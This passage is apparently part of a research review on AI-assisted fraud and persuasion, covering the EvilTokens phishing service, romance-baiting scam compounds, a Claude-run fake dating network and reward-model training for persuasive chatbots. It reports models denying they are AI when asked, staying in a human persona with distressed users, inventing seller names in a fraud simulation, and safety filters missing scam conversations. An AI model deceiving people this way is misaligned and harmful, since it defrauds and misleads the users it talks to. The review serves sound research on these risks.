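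Criminals now sell a phishing service, EvilTokens, that is close to what these researchers built. It provides other criminals with ready-made attacks. *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*, a report by the security company Huntress, describes the service as having AI built in. Buyers found it on the messaging app Telegram and paid about $1,500 plus a $500 maintenance fee.

The service abuses a Microsoft login method meant for devices where typing a password is awkward. People use a similar method to connect a television to Netflix by entering a code on their phone. In the attack, the victim enters the attacker's code on Microsoft's real website and unknowingly gives the attacker access to the account. The victim never reveals a password, and the usual second login check does not help, because the victim completes that too.

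Huntress saw the first cases on 19 February 2026. A larger wave began on 2 March and hit 344 organisations in five countries over 16 days. The emails matched the recipients' work, with construction bids and requests to sign documents, and no two were identical. After breaking into an account, the service could search the victim's mailbox for useful material and draft fraudulent payment requests in the victim's own style. Huntress says this took minutes instead of the hours a person would have needed.

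This second stage may matter more than the first email. The models in Braunschweig had only what a web search could find, and used it clumsily. An attacker inside a mailbox has real invoices, the names of the people who approve them, and more than enough of the owner's writing to imitate it. Recipients of the next email also have reason to trust it, because it comes from a real colleague's account.

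Huntress' best-known figure is a 1,380% increase in all phishing that abuses this login method, from the second half of 2025 to January–April 2026. News reports have often misunderstood it. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) presents it as the growth of EvilTokens itself. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) gives the correct meaning and describes the increase as nearly 15-fold.

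Even when read correctly, the figure does not measure the effect of tailoring. Microsoft notes that attacks of this type were previously narrow in scope, and a rare technique can grow 15-fold without becoming common. Microsoft attributes the campaign's higher success rate to automation and to a technical change that got around the codes' 15-minute time limit, neither of which depends on well-written emails.

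Huntress' evidence that AI tailored the emails is that they varied, that they fit the victims' work, and that the service advertised AI for adapting messages and getting past filters. Variety alone proves little, because ordinary software can make every email different by swapping names and phrases. The advertisements show what the sellers wanted buyers to believe. The close match to people's jobs is better evidence, but Huntress doesn't report a click rate or compare these attacks with ones that lacked the AI features.

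### Sloppy attackers

Proofpoint, a company that filters email for businesses, has a much lower opinion of attackers' use of AI. In December 2026 it published *2026: The Year of AI Slop*, which contrasts warnings about AI-assisted email attacks with a "much sloppier" reality. A month earlier, its researcher Selena Larson made the same case at a conference in Dublin. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that she dismissed the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better as "marketing nonsense".

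Larson's main phishing example is a group that Proofpoint calls TA4903, which used to impersonate US government agencies with some skill. Since it adopted AI, its emails often do not match their subject lines or attachments, and some have no text at all. It also builds fake websites with AI coding tools, and the sites look so alike that they are easier to recognise. Larson adds that perfect grammar can make a message less believable, because real people make mistakes.

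She does accept that AI has made campaigns faster and larger. The operators of DC Weekly similarly gave up quality for speed and volume when they published articles with the model's instructions still in them. If an email costs almost nothing, a criminal may earn more by sending many careless ones than by checking each one. Proofpoint does not report whether TA4903 now makes less money.

In September, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign with more personalisation than a blank email but less than a carefully researched one. The attackers sent fake invoices with a short note of approval in the name of the recipient company's real chief executive, whose details also appeared in the signature. This approach requires an attacker to look up only one name per company.

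Huntress and Proofpoint both sell security products, but they see different attacks. Huntress sells account monitoring and learned of EvilTokens through break-ins that other companies' email filters had failed to prevent, so its evidence is skewed towards attacks that worked. Proofpoint examines emails on their way to the inbox, where careless use of AI is easy to notice but a well-written AI email may look like any other, so the AI emails it identifies are disproportionately the bad ones.

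Proofpoint has also emphasised the opposite danger. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (October 2026) covers AI-written phishing that lacks the familiar warning signs, and the company's method for detecting it. Both positions can be true if attackers differ widely in skill, but we can't tell from either how many attackers are skilled and how many are not.

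### How much malicious email models write

The best independent estimate comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They estimated that by April 2025 language models had written at least 51% of the spam in their dataset and at least 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment.

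The security company Barracuda took part in the work, so it was not wholly independent. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) dates the emails from February 2022 to April 2025. To train their detectors, the researchers assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release. They used their most cautious detection method for the estimates, so the true shares may have been higher.

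Attackers used the models mostly to polish their text and to produce several versions of the same message. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies". On this evidence, criminals took up AI for volume and wording well before they used it much for tailoring. AI had spread more slowly in business email compromise, which depends more on knowing the target than spam does.

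SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* reports a later count by Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. AI-generated content made up less than 5% of the phishing emails that Hoxhunt's users reported in the first eleven months of 2025, then 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. Hoxhunt looked for signs such as explanatory comments in an email's code, which a careful attacker would delete, so it probably missed many AI-written emails. A jump that large in one month could reflect a popular new phishing kit rather than thousands of criminals changing their habits at once.

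Total phishing volume is growing too, although nobody knows how much of the growth is due to AI. Poireault (2026), in *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally*, reports that Proofpoint's phishing detections rose 4.5-fold in Europe in a year and 1.5-fold worldwide. Models that write fluent German or Polish could be one reason for the difference, but so could better detection or a few very large campaigns.

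The most direct comparison of tailoring is in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), in which three language models judged 6,000 phishing emails from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The models classified 65.6% as spear phishing, but these scored only 8.6% for personalisation. Emails generated for the study from people's social media posts scored between 75% and 92%. Real attackers were evidently making little use of models' ability to tailor emails with personal information. The sample may understate how much they personalise emails, though, because recipients are less likely to report an email that fools them.

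The same numbers show how loosely people use the term "spear phishing". Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 Barracuda report in which spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails. The share in this sample is about 650 times as high.

### Official losses

The FBI counted losses involving AI for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts these losses at nearly $893 million, from 22,364 complaints. The FBI received just over a million complaints of all kinds, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

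| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses linked to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | nearly $21 billion | nearly $893 million | about 4% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | about 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | over $30 million | about 1% |

The amounts for investment fraud and business email compromise come from the FBI, and the AI-linked portions come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI says the AI figures may be too low. A victim may notice a cloned voice or a fake video, but usually cannot tell whether a model wrote an email.

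This probably explains much of the gap between the 1% of losses from business email compromise and the 14% of such emails that Hao and colleagues attributed to models. AI-written emails may also succeed less often or bring in smaller sums, as Proofpoint's account suggests. The FBI's data cannot separate these explanations or show how much of the $893 million criminals would have stolen without AI.

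Phishing is among the crimes people report most often, but it is not among the ten that cost victims the most. The tenth, credit card and check fraud, cost them $282 million. Phishing is usually the first step in a larger crime, and when a stolen password leads to a fraudulent transfer, the loss is likely to appear under business email compromise or another heading. No official statistic therefore connects the cost of a click, which Czybik and colleagues measured, with the money attackers eventually make from it.

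## Romance scams: replacing human operators with chatbots

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone online over weeks of conversation, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where traffickers have brought thousands of people to work against their will. Nearly all the work is typing messages, which a language model could in principle do.

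In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) investigated how close the syndicates are to replacing human operators with chatbots. They interviewed 145 insiders and five victims, compared a chatbot with human operators in an experiment, and tested whether safety filters would detect the scam.

### Three stages

Gressel and colleagues call the stages hook, line and sinker. In the first, workers send huge numbers of opening messages, such as a greeting on a dating app or a text that seems meant for somebody else. Wu (2025), in *Inside the compounds of Asia’s $10 billion scam industry*, describes trafficked staff who spent 16-hour days texting "hello". When someone answers, workers ask about that person's job, family and investments, and drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply.

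In the second stage, a worker posing as someone attractive and successful writes to the target every day for weeks or months. The worker remembers details, offers sympathy and gradually brings up investing. Once the target trusts the worker, a senior member of the syndicate takes over for the third stage. The target makes a small investment, sees a profit and can often withdraw it. The target then deposits larger sums, and when they try to get the money out, the scammers invent fees or freeze the account. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

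The second stage limits how many people a syndicate can defraud. If each target needs 15 minutes a day, a worker on a 16-hour shift can handle at most 64 people. A target who loses interest after a month has taken seven and a half hours of work. By Herley's profit formula, cheaper conversation would make it worthwhile to continue with people who have less money or more doubts.

### What insiders reported

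Of the 145 insiders, 115 had done low-level work, and most of those were trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers worked out who did what in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that survivors drew and staff numbers that personnel officers confirmed. They found that 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The rest managed the operation, took the victims' money, laundered it or ran the technology.

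The paper's abstract gives the 87% as a share of all "scam labor", but one division cannot represent the more than 500 suspected sites that the researchers identified in four countries. Work does seem to be split the same way elsewhere, as insiders from different compounds agreed that low-level workers build the trust and senior staff take the money.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI in 34 of the interviews, and all 34 interviewees said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish their writing, translate, and draft replies based on the conversation so far. Managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. A minority of interviewees described trials in which one worker used a model to chat with several targets at once. The interviewees' unanimity suggests that AI is common in the compounds, but they were not a random sample,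 so some compounds may not use it.

Nobody reported a model handling the whole trust-building stage by itself. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message.

That is plausible, because a chatbot has to reread much of the conversation every time it replies. Suppose it reads 3,000 tokens for each reply and sends each target 25 replies a day. At GPT-5.4's price of $2.50 per million tokens, the reading alone costs about 19 cents a day per target, or $19 for a hundred. A compound that pays its workers little or nothing may spend less than $19 a day on a worker's food and housing.

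*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) measured the cost of running romance scams in a simulated online environment. Very small models could not run the scam by themselves, but medium-sized open-weight models could, and they cost over 90% less than human labour.

### The seven-day experiment

Gressel and colleagues tested whether people would trust a chatbot as much as a human operator. They recruited volunteers through a university and its networks, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer agreed to text with two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a member of the university with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks, but kept the relationship to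 friendship.

To avoid being recognized as a chatbot, the researchers' program delayed its replies, made them look like casual texting and sometimes started a conversation. An ordinary chatbot would have answered instantly, in long and flawless paragraphs, and never written first. The program also kept summaries of earlier days. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app.

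Of the 32 people who started the main study, 22 finished. Ten of those 22 (46%) installed the app the model recommended, and four (18%) installed the one the human recommended. Participants also gave the model higher trust scores overall (p = 0.007, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about seven times in 1,000). The model's advantage was clearest for emotional trust and a feeling of connection. The difference in how reliable the partner seemed could have been due to chance.

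The result for app installations is less certain than the one for trust. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no statistical test with the percentages. Every participant received both requests, so a test has to compare how many people installed only the model's app with how many installed only the human's. If the four who installed the human's app all installed the model's as well, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. If none of them did, chance would produce it 18% of the time, which is too often for the experiment to have shown a difference.

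The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game. The model recommended a productivity app, and had prepared for the request two days earlier with a story about helping a friend improve the app. Some participants may have found the productivity app more useful, or the story more convincing.

Participants sent the model between 70% and 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener". The human partners were doing the experiment as part of their normal jobs and may have been less attentive than the model. Real scammers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their human partners were probably less effective than real scammers, so the experiment cannot show that a model would outperform a syndicate's staff.

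The study shows even less about how many people would lose money. The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants who installed the app were partly trusting the university. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger. The participants had agreed to talk every day, whereas most people who receive a scammer's first message never answer it.

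Other differences suggest the opposite. Syndicates select people who are lonely and responsive, and can manipulate them for months. Most participants had a degree, and Gressel and colleagues expect them to have been more familiar with digital technology than typical targets. The experiment does show that a chatbot from early 2025 could keep up a false identity for a week with people who had no particular reason to doubt it.

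Several participants became suspicious. One asked the model whether it was using AI, and believed its denial. When the model forgot a participant's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the participant accepted this. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The participants also had a human partner for comparison, which a real target would not have.

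### Models that deny being AI

AI companies generally expect their models to disclose that they are AI when asked. To test whether models do so, Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the false identity from the experiment and told them to maintain it. They then asked each model whether it was an AI, using five wordings 20 times each. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 answers.

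Companies let their customers give a model a character because many honest services need one, including games and companion apps. The model cannot check whether the person chatting with it knows that the character is an AI.

More recently, Francis and colleagues found that the safeguards of the leading models held up against romance scams, but most models cooperated with a simpler fraud in Squire's *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026). Squire had ten current models play a seller who offers free garden furniture online and tries to collect a delivery fee in advance. The same model played the buyer, who paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%).

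Grok 4.7 refused every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to accept payment on delivery. But some models made up names and phone numbers when a wary buyer asked who the seller was. Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations and received the money each time. In 133 conversations across all the models, the buyer paid even though the seller had identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages.

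The 61% does not predict how people would behave, because the buyers were models and their instructions mentioned a simulation. It may also overstate the sellers' willingness to commit fraud, because Squire's instructions never mentioned that the furniture would not arrive. A model that took the fee could have been playing an honest but pushy seller. A real fraudster could also use this ambiguity by describing the task to the model in the same innocent terms.

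### Why filters miss the scam

A safety filter is separate software that checks messages and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Gressel and colleagues tested three that developers can add to a chatbot: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. For ethical reasons they could not send real scam conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues of each type. The romance dialogues covered only the first two stages, over seven simulated days of 30 to 50 turns each. The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if the filter flagged at least one message in it.

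| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

According to the abstract, the filters detected 0.0% of the romance dialogues, which does not match the table. The researchers read the flagged conversations and found that every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's filter, for example, classified some affectionate teasing as harassment.

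OpenAI's filter and Perspective mainly check for abusive language, and neither caught any other type of scam, so their failure to catch romance scams was expected. Llama Guard's result is more informative because it caught almost all the tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands, but flagged none of the romance scams, which read as friendly conversation between strangers.

An invented example shows the difficulty. A widower tells a new online friend that the house has been quiet since his daughter moved out. The friend asks what he cooks for himself these days. Two days later she asks how his daughter's new job is going. The following week she says she can't chat one evening because she is going over her investments with her uncle.

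Any of these messages could come from a real friend, and a filter that blocked them would block normal conversation too. Together they have shown that he is lonely, given him a reason to trust her, and mentioned investing in a way that invites a question. The harm comes from the order of the messages and the purpose behind them, which a filter cannot detect if it checks one message at a time. Even the full conversation may look like a friendship until money comes up.

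### Proposed remedies and their costs

Gressel and colleagues suggest software that follows a conversation over days or weeks and looks for a sequence typical of romance scams, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. They did not build or test it.

Their own findings suggest a problem with this idea. They expect syndicates to leave the final stage to people even after automating the rest, so the company that supplies the model would see the intimate messages but not the requests for money. A dating site would miss those requests too, because scammers quickly move their targets to encrypted apps.

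False alarms are the other difficulty, since real couples also become close quickly and talk about money. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million long, affectionate conversations are scams, and that a detector catches 90% of the scams and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 scams and 9,990 real relationships, so more than 90% of its alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if the service only sent a private warning, but not if it closed accounts. Warnings and delays at the moment of payment don't require anyone to monitor the relationship.

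The researchers also want companies to make models disclose that they are AI. This would have exposed the chatbot in their experiment. It would also interrupt fiction and role play in which the user already knows they are talking to an AI, unless the model could tell the difference. It would have little effect on current practice in the compounds, where workers copy replies from ChatGPT by hand and can answer "Are you a bot?" themselves. Someone running an open-weight model could remove the behaviour by fine-tuning.

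A third proposal is for users to test a partner they suspect with tasks that people do better than models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. Models improve, so users would constantly need new puzzles. A more serious problem is that many scammers are still human, and one who passed the test would seem more trustworthy than before.

### Automated conversations in 2026

The largest documented case of automation is a network of more than 20 dating apps that a Chinese studio used Claude to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes over 4,700 AI personas that talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person.

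The apps presented all their members as human, but only about a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people. The studio paid these people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which the AI personas could not do. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the model stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some with users who disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. The strong safeguards that Francis and colleagues observed are therefore less reassuring, because they only work when the model recognises a scam.

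Unlike a romance-baiting scam, the network earned money from the conversation itself. Users had to buy coins to continue chatting, so the studio did not need to persuade anyone to invest. That probably made the network easier to automate, since there was no delicate final stage to hand over to an expert. Anthropic does not report how many users paid or how much.

Scams closer to the traditional kind are still only partly automated. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts that appeared to be in Cambodia and used ChatGPT to translate and write short comments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and people who prompted ChatGPT by hand. OpenAI considered the combination unusual.

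Other companies sell such tools ready-made. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, examined two sets of software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. One could manage conversations on 15 messaging platforms, generate replies automatically and pass a target from one scammer to another. The other could translate over 100 languages and included a chatbot to help workers pose as experts in a particular industry.

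*How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (DVB, 2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and *Frontline*, describes one operator's work. Traffickers had taken Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, to a compound in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. He had four days to make each person fall in love, and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in one month, or over 1,600 a day, so most of them can have received little more than an opening message.

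Reported losses from romance scams also rose 38% last year, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. The figure does not separate scams that used AI from those that did not, so it cannot show how much AI contributed to the increase.

### Forced labour

If a model could do the work of the 87%, syndicates would have less reason to hold people captive. Gressel and colleagues think full automation is coming, partly because police can raid a compound but not a chatbot on a distant server.

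There is little sign yet that chatbots are replacing human operators. Satellite images in the Associated Press investigation show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025. So far, AI has mostly made captive workers more productive, which gives syndicates a reason to want more of them. Translation software also lets traffickers use people who do not speak the target's language. Koorimannil, whose first language is Malayalam, wrote to a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a pastry chef in Turkey. Syndicates can therefore exploit workers and defraud people from more countries. One of the programs that C4ADS examined also used AI to analyse the workers' behaviour, probably to check whether they were meeting their quotas.

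Cheaper models could eventually reverse this. If the cost estimate by Francis and colleagues holds outside a simulation, syndicates would save money by replacing most of the people who type, though they might keep some for video calls. Fewer people would suffer in compounds, but the fraud could grow, because a group would no longer need buildings, guards or the protection of local officials to run it. It would still need a fake investment platform, but one survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy cost a little over $200.

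Gressel and colleagues recommend legal immunity for people whom syndicates forced to commit fraud, closer cooperation between countries, and action against the syndicates' finances. Immunity would help the people now in the compounds. Only the financial measures would work equally well against a scam with no human operators, because the syndicate would still have to launder the money.

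## Training models on human reactions to make them more persuasive

The operators of DC Weekly and the Chinese dating apps controlled their models with written instructions. To get better results, they had to guess which changes to the instructions would work. An attacker who records how people react to the model's output can instead train the model on those reactions.

### How reactions become training data

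Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023 that advertising firms might work out this method before propagandists did. Meta has since used it for Facebook ads, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

The method starts with messages that differ only in their wording. Meta already had these, because advertisers often run several texts with the same picture, title and audience. It also records how many of the people who see each version click on it. Jiang and colleagues used these records to pair more successful texts with less successful ones for the same ad.

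They then trained a reward model to give every text a score, so that the better text in a pair would usually score higher. The standard way to do this, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

**P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))**

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If one text scores one point higher than the other, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded results as well as possible.

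In the last step, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write higher-scoring ads. They subtracted a penalty for length from each score because the model otherwise tended to write overly long ads. They also subtracted a penalty for straying far from the original model, a common safeguard against strange texts that happen to score well.

Meta tested the new model for ten weeks in 2024 with about 35,000 American advertisers. Those who had it got a click rate 6.7% higher than those whose model had only learned to imitate good ads. This is a relative increase, so a click rate of 3% would become 3.2%. Advertisers also created 18.5% more versions of their ads with the new model. Meta's system favours whichever version does best, so part of the gain in clicks may come from having more versions to choose from.

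### A reward model for political opinion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured changes of opinion, which are harder to record than clicks, by asking people for their views before and after a conversation. Its three experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. There were 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK, though some people may have taken part more than once. The preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gives the methods in detail.

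Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and opinions moved about nine points more than in the control group.

The first experiment supplied training data for the other two. The researchers fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Separately, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the participant's opinion would change. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change the participant's opinion most. This second method left the chatbot's weights unchanged.

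Copying added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. The reward model added an average of 2.32 points to two open-weight models, the smallest and largest versions of Llama 3.1. The smaller one, with 8 billion weights, went from about six points to about nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.63 points on average, and nothing in one of the two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter.

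They do not explain why copying failed. One possibility is that many of the most persuasive conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, and a model cannot learn much from imitating those. Choosing among 12 replies to the same person avoids this problem, at least when the reply is chosen.

The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could use reward models to build highly persuasive chatbots and bypass the safeguards of commercial ones. Their experiment does not quite show this, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. The small Llama model therefore relied on a far larger model throughout, and OpenAI could have refused to allow the fine-tuning. An attacker who wanted to avoid OpenAI would need an open-weight reward model, which the researchers did not test. This is probably a minor obstacle today,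 because the best open-weight models have long outperformed the GPT-4o of 2024. But nobody seems to have repeated the reward-model test on people, so the 2.32 points rest on one team's work.

### Tailoring political arguments

In the same experiments, tailoring added only 0.43 points (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64). Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: putting information about the participant into the model's instructions, fine-tuning models on conversations that included it, and giving it to the reward model. The information included the participant's first rating, their explanation of it and, in the later experiments, facts such as age, education and party. No method added more than one point.

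This looks very different from the university phishing experiment, where tailoring nearly doubled the click rate in the fairest comparison. An email has one chance to seem relevant, but in a conversation people reveal what they think with every reply, so even a model that starts with no information about them can respond to their doubts. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the value of knowing some facts in advance, not the full value of adapting to a person.

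Conversation made a larger difference. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A chat contains more text than a short message, so adaptation may explain only part of the gain.

The models also lacked the kind of information that a romance scammer collects over several weeks, such as a recent bereavement or a quarrel with a son. Party membership and level of education are less useful for persuasion than details like these. The finding is good evidence that a campaign could not change many minds by feeding voters' demographic data to a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about what someone who knows the target well could do.

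### Facts and speed

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive. Across all eight sets, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change.

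They think the reward model worked partly the same way, because it led the open-weight models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. But at 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a better choice of claims or a more agreeable tone.

Telling newer models to use facts does not always make them more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave this instruction to seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants and found no overall advantage. In the second experiment, GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20 percentage points when it could argue as it liked, and by 11 when it had to rely on information. Claude and Grok were somewhat more persuasive with the instruction.

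Chen and colleagues also had a model rate the style of 4,790 conversations. Citing sources and numbers had no clear connection with how much people changed their views. Urging people to do something, such as call a representative, had the strongest connection, though the model may have suggested it because they were already being persuaded. If the most persuasive style differs between models, feedback training would be more useful to a propagandist than copying a style from a published experiment, because it identifies what works for the particular model.

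Models' speed gives them another advantage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and needed about a minute and a half.

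In a follow-up, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Coaching narrowed the gap, but the AI still won by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared when it was limited to replies of about 50 words at a human pace.

This limit matters for deception because a persona that is supposed to be human cannot send 300 words within a second, which is why Gressel and colleagues made their chatbot delay its messages. A covert campaign would therefore lose the models' lead over the best human persuaders, but it would still match them, and could do so in thousands of conversations at once.

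### Accuracy

A model with web search checked 466,769 of the models' claims from the 2025 experiments and rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But most methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Using the reward model lowered the share in open-weight models by 2.2 percentage points. Copying successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points but did not make the models more persuasive.

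False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. Telling the largest Llama model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A simpler explanation for the loss of accuracy is that a model making many claims for one side may run out of true ones. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise.

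### Training on simulated audiences

Collecting 56,283 conversations with real people takes time and money. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used an audience of chatbots instead. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for American candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The title is their name for competitive success that comes with a loss of honesty and safety.

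GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters. The appendix gives two examples, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The model being trained wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. Every character then commented on both and voted for one.

El and Zou used the results in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the version that most characters preferred, discarded the other and fine-tuned the model on the winner. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the comments. Its training minimised this sum:

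**loss = −log P(winning message) − Σ log P(comment of character i)**

P is the probability the model assigns to a text, and the sum covers all 20 characters. A low loss means the model is likely to write winning messages and can predict what the audience will say about a message. Unlike a vote, which shows only which version won, a comment may also reveal the detail that made it win. Text feedback did slightly better on average.

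The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split against the untrained model, so a 6.3% increase in sales means the trained model won 56.3% of the votes.

The sales and election figures also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which increased deceptive pitches by 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in deceptive pitches came from Llama after text feedback. In the elections, the gain came from Llama and the increase in disinformation from Qwen.

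Several of the large percentages describe small numbers. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing was a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in a test set of 1,024. Repeated checks of the same untrained pitches differed by more than that. For social media, the gain and the harms in the abstract do come from a single run, but the other runs look quite different:

| Social media posts | Votes won against untrained model | Disinformation before training | After training |
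|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Qwen's 188.6% increase was from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama became both more popular and less inaccurate. With text feedback, the two models ended up at fairly similar rates, perhaps because the same audience drew both towards the same style.

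"Disinformation" here also means only that a checking model found a number or quantity in a post that was not in the source article. In one example, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. The check would miss a false accusation without numbers, and it would count a correct number as disinformation if the article didn't include it.

El and Zou repeated the training with a different simulated audience, whom they described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again won more votes, and populist language and misleading sales pitches again increased on average. But disinformation in campaign speeches did not increase, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the abstract's: training for popularity often makes a model less honest, by an amount that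 depends on the model, the task and the audience.

El and Zou tested only one set of sales pitches on real people, those Llama wrote after training with text feedback. Participants preferred them to the untrained model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The result is less certain than El and Zou's statistical test suggests, because the test treats every choice as independent, but only 38 people made the 925 choices, using 49 pairs of pitches. El and Zou also did not examine whether people preferred the pitches that contained false claims. Even so, the model apparently learned something about what real shoppers like from the simulated audience's feedback.

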